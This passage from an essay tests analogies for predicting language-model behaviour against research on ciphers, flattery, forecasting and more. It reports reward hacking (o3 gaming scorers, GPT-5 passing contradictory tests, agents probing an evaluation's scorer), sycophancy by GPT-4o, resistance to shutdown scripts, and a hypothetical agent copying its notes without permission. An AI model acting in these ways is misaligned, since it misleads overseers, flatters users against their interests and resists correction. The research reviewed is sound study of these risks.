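To vary how likely the correct answers were, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site and made a second set by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length. For example, people building a bridge became dogs climbing a jungle. They then shuffled those words to make a third set that was close to nonsense. The decoding rule is the same for all three sets, but GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the likely sentences correctly and only 13 per cent of the least likely. When the task was to reverse the order of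 the words, it scored 97 per cent on the likely sentences and 53 per cent on the least likely.

Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. For two possible readings of a coded word, one common and one rare:

odds of common over rare = P(code | common) / P(code | rare) × P(common) / P(rare)

The first ratio compares how well the coded letters fit each word, and the second compares how common the words are. In one test sentence, GPT-4 decoded the made-up name "Annathon" as "Annabeth". Suppose its imperfect decoding favoured "Annathon" by 10 to 1, but "Annabeth" was 50 times as likely beforehand. The combined odds would then be 1/10 × 50, or 5 to 1 in favour of "Annabeth". McCoy and colleagues had the model always choose its most probable word, so it would get this name wrong every time.

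If the model understood the cipher better and the letters favoured "Annathon" by 1,000 to 1, the right name would be 20 times as likely as the wrong one. If it understood the cipher perfectly, word frequency would have no effect. The theory therefore predicts which cases are harder but doesn't imply that a model can never do them, as McCoy and colleagues point out. They also don't claim that a model performs this calculation internally. The theory doesn't explain every error either. In the same sentence, GPT-4 turned "Copyright" into "Prophetic", which isn't a more common word.

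The predictions and the first results appeared in the same paper, so readers have to trust that the predictions came first. OpenAI's o1, released a year later and trained to reason through problems before answering, provided a cleaner test. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1 did far better than earlier models but still followed the same pattern, although many people had expected such training to remove weaknesses of this sort. On the cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely sentences to 92 per cent for the most likely. This gap of 45 percentage points is no smaller than GPT-4's gap of 38, though the two papers may have grouped the sentences slightly differently.

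The effect of task frequency shrank, with o1 about equally good at the common and rare versions of each task on the original tests, possibly because the tests had become too easy to show a difference. When McCoy and colleagues made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i", o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It also wrote far more hidden reasoning to decode text shifted by 12 letters than text shifted by 13, even where its accuracy was nearly the same. Extra reasoning seems to make up for unfamiliarity, though it takes longer.

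Other, less controlled studies have similar results. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), with a shift of 12, GPT-4o got at most 36 per cent of natural text and at most 20 per cent of random text exactly right. *CipherBank* (2025) sorts decoding errors by type. In one set of its results for rot-13, wrongly decoded names made up 38 per cent of the errors and failures of reasoning only 1.4 per cent. Names are the hardest part of a message to guess from the surrounding words, so the theory would predict errors there.

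Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, tried to observe the second ratio on its own. They gave strings of random letters to three small models from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2 families and asked which shift had produced each string. Random letters favour no shift, so an unbiased model would give each of the 26 possible shifts a probability of about 4 per cent. All three models clearly favoured some shifts, as McCoy's account requires, but the pattern differed from model to model. The patterns should have been much more alike if the frequency of ciphers on the internet were the only cause.

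A system that can run code can now decode any shift cipher exactly, so nobody needs the theory to decide whether to trust a chatbot with rot-13, but it is still useful as evidence about the analogies. Someone who thinks of a model as a lossy summary of text, a blurry picture of the web, or Karpathy's statistical ghost has reason to expect mistakes that drift towards familiar wording. There is no reason to expect the mistakes of an alien, or of a person who had understood the rule, to drift towards common English names.

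### Approval from users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI explained in May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users in small trials had liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the update.

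Karpathy described much the same mechanism seven months later, too late to count as a forecast. An earlier warning came in 2021, when Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, described a possible AI system that had learned from training on human approval to look good to its supervisors. She called it a "Sycophant" and raised it as a risk, without saying how common it would be.

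Studies from before and after the rollback found that the tendency is widespread. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2023 that five leading assistants all showed it. In the human ratings used in training, they also found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer a rater preferred. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with people on requests for personal advice. The models endorsed the user's actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving someone. People who received the flattering answers rated them as better and were more willing to use the model again, so the human preference that produces flattery in training also seems to reward it in use.

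A related failure is accepting a user's false statement, which could result from sycophancy or from a lack of knowledge. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested models on questions that take a false claim for granted. When the wording presupposed the claim most strongly, reasoning models left between 37 and 70 per cent of the false claims unchallenged. Their written reasoning suggests that a lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain these failures. In a sample of them, the models expressed some uncertainty 57 per cent of the time, and in most of those cases they went on to assemble supporting evidence that contained small errors.

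Karpathy's earlier, more careful prediction was that flattery should be worst where users can't check the answer. Personal advice is a natural place to look because nobody can mark it right or wrong. A proper test would give the same model questions that differ only in how easily the user can check the reply, but these studies did not.

Sycophancy is well established, but it does little to show which analogy is best. A ghost shaped by upvotes would be likely to flatter, as would a persona eager to help, a junior employee or a dog. Sycophancy counts mildly against the simplest version of the library comparison, because a library doesn't change its books to suit the reader. Farrell and colleagues could reply that the owners of a cultural technology have always adjusted it to please customers.

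### Interest in the scorer

Karpathy also expected models to guess at the task behind the prompt and at how to earn its reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, had already described the general worry as "reward hacking", which means earning a high score in a way the designer didn't intend.

METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7 per cent of its attempts at one collection of software tasks and 30 per cent at another. METR thought the difference was probably because the model could see the scoring code in the second collection. When METR asked o3 afterwards whether its behaviour matched what the user wanted, it answered no ten times out of ten, so misunderstanding the request doesn't seem to be the cause.

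*ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, avoids the need to judge intentions by changing the tests for ordinary coding tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. A model can pass only by putting the tests ahead of the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time on one set of these tasks. Many programmers who found such a contradiction might also trust the tests, but an honest one would at least mention the problem.

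The most striking case is the Hugging Face attack. In its August 2026 investigation, METR concluded that the agents seemed to be driven mainly by an interest in how the evaluation's scorer worked, and much less by the chance of stealing the answers. Karpathy's description of an "innate urge to guess at the underlying environment" fits this finding better than the usual idea of cheating does. He published it in November 2025, before the attack but after a good deal of milder evidence. The finding rests partly on the agents' written reasoning, which is an imperfect guide to what caused their behaviour, and one incident can't show how common such interest is.

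The animal analogy would have served just as well here. In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was watching the questioner, who relaxed slightly when the horse reached the right number. Hans had learned what the people in front of him would reward, but he couldn't do the sums. An animal trainer who expected the same of a language model would have been right. Karpathy warns against thinking of models as animals, but on this point the two are alike because both learn from reward, and anyone who followed his warning would have rejected a good prediction.

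### Uneven ability

McCoy and colleagues found that the splitting of text into tokens doesn't fully explain why models miscount letters. GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9 per cent of 1,000 single-token words, so it could retrieve the letters even though it was poor at counting them. Its counts were also affected by how common a number is in ordinary text. In one example, it answered 30 for both a string of 30 letters and a string of 29, and 30 is the more common number.

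Correcting a model's answer to a famous question, such as the one about "strawberry", doesn't necessarily fix its weakness at counting letters. In August 2025, users found that the newly released GPT-5 sometimes miscounted the letter b in "blueberry". Its replies varied, partly because OpenAI's software sent some questions to a stronger model and others to a weaker one.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use much the same mathematics as for the cipher to explain why models advise people to walk to the car wash. The question contains two cues. The short distance suggests walking, while the car wash requires a car. In their simplified model, the ratio between the two answers depends on how often each cue has gone with its kind of answer in the training text:

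P(walk) / P(drive) ≈ frequency of "short distance, so walk" / frequency of "car wash, so bring the car" × relative confidence of the two answers

Many texts connect short distances with walking, but few explain that a car wash needs a car. If the first pattern is 20 times as common and each cue supports its answer equally strongly, the model will favour "walk" by 20 to 1. This assumes that nothing else in the question changes the weight of the two cues. That is a large assumption, because reading a question means working out what matters in it. Hu and colleagues accept that the assumption fails when a model has often seen the two cues together. The car-wash question is now widely discussed online, so their theory implies that newer models should get it right but still fail on unfamiliar questions of the same kind.

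With help from a GPT model, they wrote 500 such everyday questions, each with a tempting option that wouldn't work. Gemini got 3.6 per cent wrong, GPT 8.8 per cent, Claude 16.2 per cent and DeepSeek 36.4 per cent. Because the questions were designed to mislead, these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The tenfold difference between Gemini and DeepSeek is more informative. The companies all train on enormous quantities of similar text, so differences in word frequency are unlikely to explain a gap that large. Later training, or the amount of reasoning before an answer, probably explains more of it.

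Riddles allow a tighter comparison, because a small change can remove the trick but keep the familiar form. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the last word to "Monday", so that the riddle could be solved by counting the days. They gave 30 such pairs to nine models, ten times each. The models answered 84.9 per cent of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7 per cent of the altered ones. The pattern was reversed among 100 people, who answered 50.5 per cent of the originals and 80.5 per cent of the altered versions correctly.

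Memorisation seems to explain much of this. When Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40 per cent of each riddle, some models completed up to 43 per cent of the riddles almost word for word. Models were more likely to solve the riddles they had memorised well, but also more likely to get the altered versions of those riddles wrong.

The comparison with people isn't quite even, though, because the models had memorised many of the riddles, while Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from participants who already knew a riddle (only eight of 600 cases). Someone who has told the cowboy joke for years might also answer "the horse is called Friday" before noticing the change. Researchers would have to test people who had memorised the riddles to find out whether the error is peculiar to language models. The models also answered without extended reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro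 usually detected that the altered riddles had no trick.

Two other tests found the same weakness. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) changed 25 classic puzzles into 149 variants with new answers, and 11 models that were nearly perfect on the originals often gave the old solution. Asking the models to think step by step helped, but they still did worse on the variants than on the originals. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), accuracy on famous probability problems fell by more than 20 per cent on average when the wording disguised them. One altered problem was based on the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant should switch doors after the host opens a losing one. Switching was a mistake in the new version, but several models still recommended it.

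People sometimes show this kind of unevenness too. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed single words in everyday problems about cause and effect, and found that people and models went wrong in similar ways. Different models also made strikingly consistent errors, even on individual questions. Both results fit Karpathy's later admission that human ability is jagged too. They also weaken the argument that a silly mistake proves no mind is at work, since the human participants made silly mistakes as well.

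Shift ciphers show that Karpathy needs both parts of his explanation, that a task is "verifiable" and that "labs care" about it. A program can check a decoded message instantly, yet GPT-4 failed on most of the unlikely messages, and no company was likely to earn much from better decoding. But it is hard to know what laboratories care about without looking at what their models do well, and if a model's success is the evidence that its laboratory cares, no result could count against the explanation.

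His chess example is one of the few with outside support. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper from OpenAI, says that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, but only those by players rated at least 1,800, a strong club standard. This confirms that somebody selected the data, but it doesn't show how much of GPT-4's improvement came from the games and how much from greater general ability. OpenAI could find out by training two otherwise identical models, one with the games and one without. Outsiders could try a cheaper test. Before a new model appears, they could list checkable tasks, note which already have a well-known public benchmark, and predict that the model will improve most on those. Benchmarks are a rough sign of what companies want to advertise, but outsiders can see them in advance.

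### Rude, polite and threatening prompts

Karpathy says yelling at a model makes no difference, but Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in May 2025 that models tend to do better when people threaten them.

Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested Brin's idea that summer. They added threats or offers of money to hard multiple-choice questions and gave each question to several models many times. On average, neither reliably changed accuracy. On individual questions, however, the same wording could raise or lower accuracy considerably, and the researchers found no way to predict which.

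Studies of politeness in prompts have found small effects in conflicting directions. Ziqi Yin and colleagues reported in 2024 that rude prompts often made older models worse. In October 2025 Om Dobariya and Akhil Kumar wrote 50 questions in five tones and found that GPT-4o answered 80.8 per cent correctly when the prompt was very polite and 84.8 per cent when it was very rude. That difference amounts to two questions out of 50, so a different set of questions could easily have reversed the order.

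Karpathy is therefore about right if he means that yelling is useless as a technique, but yelling can still change how well a model answers a particular question. Suppose a threat raises a model's success rate from 40 to 70 per cent on one question and lowers it from 70 to 40 per cent on another. The average stays the same, but the user with the second question is less likely to get a correct answer. McCoy and colleagues expected this sensitivity to wording and listed it among the effects of training a model to predict the next word.

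Multiple-choice questions also give an anxious or offended persona little opportunity to affect the model's behaviour. Having an agent work for hours with an abusive user would be a better test, especially if the researchers measured shortcuts and false reports as well as correct answers. Gemini's apparent panic while playing Pokémon is a reason to try this, though it is only an anecdote.

### Resistance to shutdown

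Karpathy's lists include self-preservation for animals but not for language models. Experiments done before he published them had already given reason to question that difference. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, gave models simple mathematics problems and warned them that a script would soon shut the computer down. In the first version of the test, in 2025, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the prompt also asked it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in seven.

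Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the instructions were ambiguous. The models were told to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda stated plainly that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. On their reading, the models had been trying to do as they were told and had no wish to survive.

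Palisade responded by testing more models with clearer instructions, and some still interfered, very often in certain conditions. Resistance also increased when Palisade's prompt included a statement that the model would never run again. An interest only in finishing the problems can't easily explain this increase, because the statement doesn't change the work. A desire to survive would explain it, and so would the persona account if the model is playing a character who wants to live.

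The dispute is partly about which experiment would settle it. If models resist shutdown only because it would interrupt the task, they should not resist a shutdown that comes after the last problem. If they resist because they are playing a character, the resistance should change with the character, so that a model playing a weary monk resists less than one playing a rebellious robot. Only a drive that belongs to the network itself should produce resistance both after the last problem and across different characters. The experiments described here varied the instructions but did not compare all of these conditions.

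The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-preservation could arise from the pursuit of almost any goal, and his argument fits the behaviour here better than Karpathy's lists do. There is much less evidence about the other drives Karpathy mentions, such as those for status and reproduction.

### How the predictions compare

The dates in the table refer to the first clear public statement of each prediction, which in several cases was not Karpathy's.

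| Prediction | Did it come before the evidence? | Did it hold? | Other analogies that lead to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors drift towards common text, even in exact tasks | Yes for o1, since McCoy and colleagues published it a year earlier | Yes, in the models tested, though code can now do the cipher task | Lossy summary, blurry picture, parrot |
| Models flatter their users | Cotra raised the risk in 2021, but Karpathy wrote after the GPT-4o rollback | Yes | Eager employee, dog, helpful persona |
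| Models try to work out how they earn reward | Yes in general terms, from 2016, and Karpathy's version came before the Hugging Face attack | Yes, at rates that differ greatly between tests | Trained animal such as Clever Hans |
| Ability is uneven and follows what is checkable and what laboratories care about | No, since the best-known failures came first | The unevenness is clear, but nobody has tested the explanation independently | Alien mind and bag of words, for the unevenness |
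| Yelling makes no difference | No, as the main studies came out in 2024 and 2025 | Roughly true on average, false for single questions | Library or any other tool |
| Models have no animal drive to preserve themselves | No, as the first shutdown tests came earlier in 2025 | Disputed, because some models resist and the cause is unclear | Library and operating system, while the shoggoth suggests the opposite |

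## How well people predict language models

Most of the predictions in that table came from researchers who had studied how language models are trained, but Karpathy claims that a good mental model improves prediction for people more generally. To assess his claim, we need to know how well people predict language models now, what they base their predictions on, and whether other methods do better.

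### Generalising from a few answers

Most people learn what a chatbot can do by trying it. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how users then decide what else it can do. They call this the "human generalization function". It takes a question and the model's answer, and returns how likely the person now thinks the model is to get another question right. Someone who sees a model solve a college physics problem may expect it to manage elementary arithmetic, but will probably conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

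To measure the function, the researchers asked survey participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. This produced 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic. The survey did not name the models, so participants could not draw on what they knew about a particular one.

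People did not change their estimate for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, but the changes they did make followed a pattern. Given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that had not, BERT, a small language model trained on the survey, identified the pair that had 81 per cent of the time. A rule based only on whether the earlier answer was right did so 60 per cent of the time. BERT's predictions also suggest that people revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

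People can generalise consistently and still be wrong. Vafa and colleagues point out that a model's success in use depends on which questions people give it:

success in use = Σ h(x) × t(x)

Here h(x) is the share of the user's questions that are question x, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. In an example adapted from theirs, one model can do only arithmetic. A better model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user tries both, gives the weaker model only arithmetic, and gets correct answers every time. The user sees the better model solve a multivariable problem, so trusts it with equal numbers of questions from all three subjects, and it gets a third of them wrong. The better model therefore does worse on the questions it receives, even though it can do everything the weaker one can.

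Vafa and colleagues then estimated how well people's expectations matched the actual performance of eight models, on a scale from 0 to 1. When right and wrong answers counted equally, the match was best for GPT-4 (0.569) and worst for Alpaca, a much smaller model (0.466). They also considered a user who wants to be 99 per cent sure before relying on a model. For this user, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, and the match was worst for GPT-4 (0.379) and best for Alpaca (0.392).

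The reversal is a difference of only 0.013, which could easily be chance, because the scores rest on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on BERT's imitation of the participants. The level of the scores is more informative than their order. Because wrong answers are weighted so heavily, each score is close to one minus people's average confidence on the questions that the model got wrong. People would therefore have given each model a roughly 60 per cent chance of correctly answering the questions it got wrong. GPT-4 made fewer mistakes, but people were no better at predicting them.

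In one case, participants who saw a version of Llama 2 correctly answer a question about David Hume's theory of morality became more confident that it could make a simple moral judgement. It then failed to say which was clearly wrong, sticking a knife in somebody's heart or taking away a son's games for skipping school. The participants' reasoning would have worked for a philosophy student. Karpathy's warning is useful here, because they had assumed that abilities that go together in humans would also go together in a language model.

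Someone who heeded the warning would generalise less from each success. They would avoid some mistakes but also overlook tasks the model does well. Whether their forecasts improved overall would depend on whether they also knew where the model is weak, which they can't learn from the word "ghost".

### Difficulty and confidence as guides

People can also predict a model's performance from how hard the task seems to them. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested this on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as rearranging a schedule. The researchers rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100 based on people's expectations.

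The models did worse on questions that people thought were harder, so people can predict their performance to some extent, which is a modest point against calling them alien. But there was almost no level of difficulty at which people could safely assume a correct answer. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and it still failed some of the easiest ones. Science was an exception, as GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues describe a user who has seen a model add numbers of 50 digits or more and is then baffled when it fails at "Add 3913 and 92".

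Early models often responded to hard questions without answering them. Later training largely replaced these responses with plausible answers, many of them wrong, so users also lost a useful warning sign. When participants checked the answers, they often accepted wrong ones, and they did not become more suspicious as the questions got harder. They judged answers reliably only on easy additions and many of the anagrams, where checking takes little effort.

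The study covers models only up to GPT-4 and excludes systems that use tools or extended reasoning. In a companion document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected similar failures from o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but selected examples cannot show how common a failure is. Today's models rarely fail at short additions, so the safe areas have probably grown. People found the altered riddles easier than the originals, while several recent models did worse on them, which suggests that human difficulty is still an imperfect guide to what models get wrong.

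Users might instead judge each answer by how the model explains it. For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Each participant estimated the chance that each of 40 answers was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it gave to its possible answers. Chatbot users don't normally see these probabilities.

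When people saw the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates were higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen incorrect one about 59 to 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent, and the models' internal confidence achieved 75 to 78 per cent. The models therefore contained information about their reliability that their explanations left out. Participants could also overrule the model on the multiple-choice questions. When they did, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39 per cent of the time.

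Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. A better mental model might help, because someone who knows that a language model can write a fluent defence of almost any answer has a reason to ignore the length. The study did not test whether telling people this would work. But no mental model can recover information that the text leaves out. People's estimates of whether an answer was right improved when phrases such as "I am not sure" matched the model's internal confidence. Changing what the model writes may therefore help users more here than giving them a better mental model.

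### Researchers' forecasts

Language models can surprise even specialists who know how developers train them. Before publishing their work on emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues gave researchers a long list of possible experimental results, mixing the real findings with other plausible ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the model's hostility to humans and its references to Hitler.

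This protects well against hindsight. It is also some evidence that not everybody already believed the persona selection model's explanation of the result. But a rating of surprise is not a probability, so nobody can score it as a forecast. To test Karpathy's claim, the survey would also have needed to record how each researcher pictured a language model and compare the answers of researchers who pictured it differently.

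In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arranged for experienced forecasters to make probability forecasts of the best scores that AI systems would reach on several tests. For June 2022, they expected 12.7 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, and the actual score was 50.3 per cent. They expected 57.1 per cent on a broad test of academic knowledge, and the actual score was 67.5 per cent. These errors show that general forecasting skill was not enough to predict the speed of progress, which depends on money and computing power as well as on what kind of thing a model is.

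### Physical, design and intentional stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we predict its behaviour using its physical state and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will do what its makers built it to do, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring from the time set on its dial, without knowing whether it contains springs or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly.

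Someone could predict a chess program's moves in all three ways. They could in principle follow the current through every circuit, or study the code, but it is much quicker to assume that the program wants to win and will find the best move. Each shortcut saves work but adds an assumption that may be false. The design stance fails if the clock is broken, and the intentional stance fails if the program has a bug or isn't good enough to see the best move.

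The nearest equivalent of the physical stance for a language model is to carry out every multiplication in the network. This gives exact probabilities for the next token, but it amounts to running the model, so it can't give the result beforehand. The design stance is harder to apply to a language model than to a clock, because developers don't specify most of the behaviour. But they do choose what the training rewards, and this can partly take the place of a design. McCoy and colleagues reasoned this way when they predicted that errors would drift towards common text, and Karpathy did too when he listed the pressures on language models. The advice to ask what the Assistant would do applies the intentional stance to a character.

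Thinking about the Assistant and thinking about the network behind it lead to different predictions, so users often need to switch between the two within one conversation. A user who thinks of a chatbot as a conscientious assistant will correctly predict that it will refuse to help forge a prescription, but will wrongly expect it to count the words in a long essay carefully when it has no tools. Much of the disagreement between Karpathy and the defenders of the persona view is about when to switch.

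The intentional stance is also the basis of the interpretationism that Lederman and Mahowald drew on, but people can test how well the stance predicts behavior without accepting interpretationism's account of belief.

### Predicting choices from beliefs

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran such a test on nine models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Terra. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a recorded game of Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would score higher. For each case, Smolin and Wilder asked the model 16 separate questions. Some called for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

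If a model has something like a belief about a patient, a single number should account for all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder call this number z and let it range from 0 to 1. They inferred it from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the others.

They put many of the decisions in three forms that should lead to the same choice. One prompt might tell the model to act if the chance of disease is above 20 per cent. Another might say that missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm, and a third might offer a bet that wins four points or loses one. All three favour acting when the probability is above one in five. For a model with no general leaning towards or against acting, their formula can be written as:

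odds of acting = (odds of z / odds of the threshold)^β

β measures how sharply the model's choices change around the threshold. Suppose z is 25 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 3, and β is 3. A threshold of 20 per cent has odds of 1 to 4. The ratio is then 4/3, and its cube is about 2.4, so the model should recommend the test about 70 per cent of the time. If the threshold rises to one third, or odds of 1 to 2, the ratio falls to 2/3, and the model should recommend the test only 23 per cent of the time.

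This worked well for the most capable models. When two cases had different outcomes, the predictions ranked them correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. They remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two of the three forms of the question, or two of the three subjects, and tested it on the remaining one. More complicated versions, including one with two hidden numbers for each case, did no better. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, which often needed a higher probability before acting if the prompt described the decision as a bet.

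A statistical program made these predictions, but a person could use a rough version of the method. For the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. To predict whether a model will recommend a test, a person could therefore ask it how likely the disease is and compare the answer with the threshold. The intentional stance also worked better for more capable models. If calling a model a "ghost" makes people stop talking about its beliefs altogether, they may miss some good predictions.

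The result is about consistency, so a model could pass while being consistently wrong about who the werewolf is. A spreadsheet, which has no mind, would also do very well if it calculated each patient's risk and recommended a test whenever the risk was above some level. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. Their cases were also single decisions with two possible states of the world, which is very different from predicting what an agent will do over three days.

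In a further experiment, two models reasoned about the same case several times and gave probabilities after each line of reasoning. About half the variation in a model's answers to a case came from which line of reasoning it had followed, so a prediction based on one conversation was usually less accurate for another. People who speak of what "Claude thinks" or "GPT thinks" may be averaging over conversations that reached different conclusions.

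### Predicting from the demands of a task

In 2025 Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and others who had worked on the study of difficulty published *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. The paper introduced ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", a method that uses neither beliefs nor analogies. It replaces the single scale of difficulty with 18 scales, which cover abilities such as attention and logical reasoning, knowledge of different fields, and other features such as how long and how unusual the task is. GPT-4o followed written instructions to rate about 16,000 test questions on every scale.

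The results of a model on these questions give it a profile of abilities. Its level on a scale is roughly the demand at which it succeeds half the time. With only one scale, the prediction for a new question could be:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (ability − demand)))

k sets how quickly success falls as demand rises. For a model with an ability of 3.5 and k equal to 2, the chance of success is 88 per cent on a question with a demand of 2.5, and 12 per cent on one with a demand of 4.5. The real system learns how to combine all 18 ratings.

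ADeLe predicted success on individual questions better than methods that used only the text, particularly for new kinds of task. Its accuracy was about 88 per cent for GPT-4o and for the largest version of Llama 3.1. That figure slightly overstates the method's skill, because always predicting success would also score well on a model that is usually right. Still, the method can represent a model that answers questions about Hume's theory correctly but fails at a simple moral choice, because it doesn't assume that knowledge and judgement go together.

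The scale for unusual tasks is especially relevant to the analogies. It expresses much the same idea as McCoy and colleagues' prediction about rare tasks, but as a rating that forecasters can use without knowing the ghost analogy.

But the method needs a large set of results from the model, and it covers only tasks with answers that can be marked, so it can't be used to predict whether a model will flatter a user or resist a shutdown. People can at least use analogies to guess at such behavior, even for a model that nobody has tested. If a better mental model helps people predict, it would matter most in these cases.

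### Karpathy's qualification

By April 2026, Karpathy was making a weaker claim than he had in November. Stephanie Zhan of the investment firm Sequoia asked him what the ghost framing changes about how people build, deploy, evaluate or trust these systems. According to the transcript he published, he replied that a person with a good model of what the systems are and are not will be "more competent at using them". He was unsure of the framing's "direct practical power" and could not offer five obvious ways it would improve anyone's system. A language model had tidied the transcript, so the wording may not be exactly his.

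The November post was about predicting models, and this answer is mostly about using them. A competent user can check a model's work without having foreseen the mistake. Karpathy gives the example of an app he built with the help of an agent. Customers signed in with a Google account and paid through the payment company Stripe, and the agent tried to match payments to accounts by email address. Customers who had used different addresses might never have received what they paid for. Karpathy knew that such a system needs a permanent identifier for each user, but this is knowledge about software, and it would have helped him just as much if a human colleague had made the mistake.

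The summary published with the transcript, which a language model also wrote, comes closer to a method of prediction. It gives a "rough formula" for where a model will be unusually strong:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

Because the formula multiplies its terms, it implies that a task with almost no training data will not become a strength, however easy the task is to check. The formula gives no units and no way to measure training attention from outside a company, so it can't yet produce a number. But none of its four terms refers to ghosts or animals, so someone could measure them all and make good forecasts while thinking of the model as an animal.

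### An experiment to test the claim

None of the studies described so far gave people different analogies and then scored their forecasts. Chen and colleagues came close with their machine, tool and companion videos, but they measured beliefs and reliance instead of forecasts. They suggest that others use similar short videos to study different ways of explaining AI. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers behind ImpossibleBench, published an online quiz that scored visitors' forecasts of how likely GPT-4 was to complete each of a series of tasks, but he did not assign them different ways of thinking about the model.

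An experiment could test whether analogies help people predict language models. All participants would read the same plain account, which would explain how developers train a model, that its weights stay fixed, and what its context contains. Researchers would then randomly assign them to five groups. Three groups would each read a different analogy, comparing a language model to a ghost, an animal, or a library. A fourth group would read other text of the same length, with no analogy. Without this group, researchers couldn't tell whether a good result for the ghost analogy came from the analogy itself or from the facts Karpathy uses to explain it. The fifth group would spend the same time trying out an older model, because practice is the obvious alternative to an analogy.

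Everyone would then forecast the behaviour of an unreleased model. Supporters of each analogy could propose some of the behaviours to forecast, and the researchers could draw others at random from ordinary use. If the researchers included only behaviours on which the analogies disagree, they would learn which analogy predicts those behaviours better, but not whether it helps with the questions people usually have.

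The Brier score is a standard way to mark such forecasts:

Brier score = (p − o)²

p is the probability that the person gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The score also rewards honesty. A person who really thinks an event has a 30 per cent chance can expect to score 0.21 by saying so, and 0.25 by saying either 10 or 50 per cent.

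Suppose the behaviour is that an agent, told that its notes will be deleted when it finishes a task, copies them somewhere else without permission. People in the ghost group might give this a 10 per cent chance, because ghosts have no drive to survive. The animal group might say 60 per cent, and the no-analogy group 30 per cent. The researchers then run the test 100 times, and the agent copies its notes in 20 of them. The average scores are:

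| Group | Forecast | Score if it copies (20 runs) | Score if it does not (80 runs) | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Animal | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| No analogy | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

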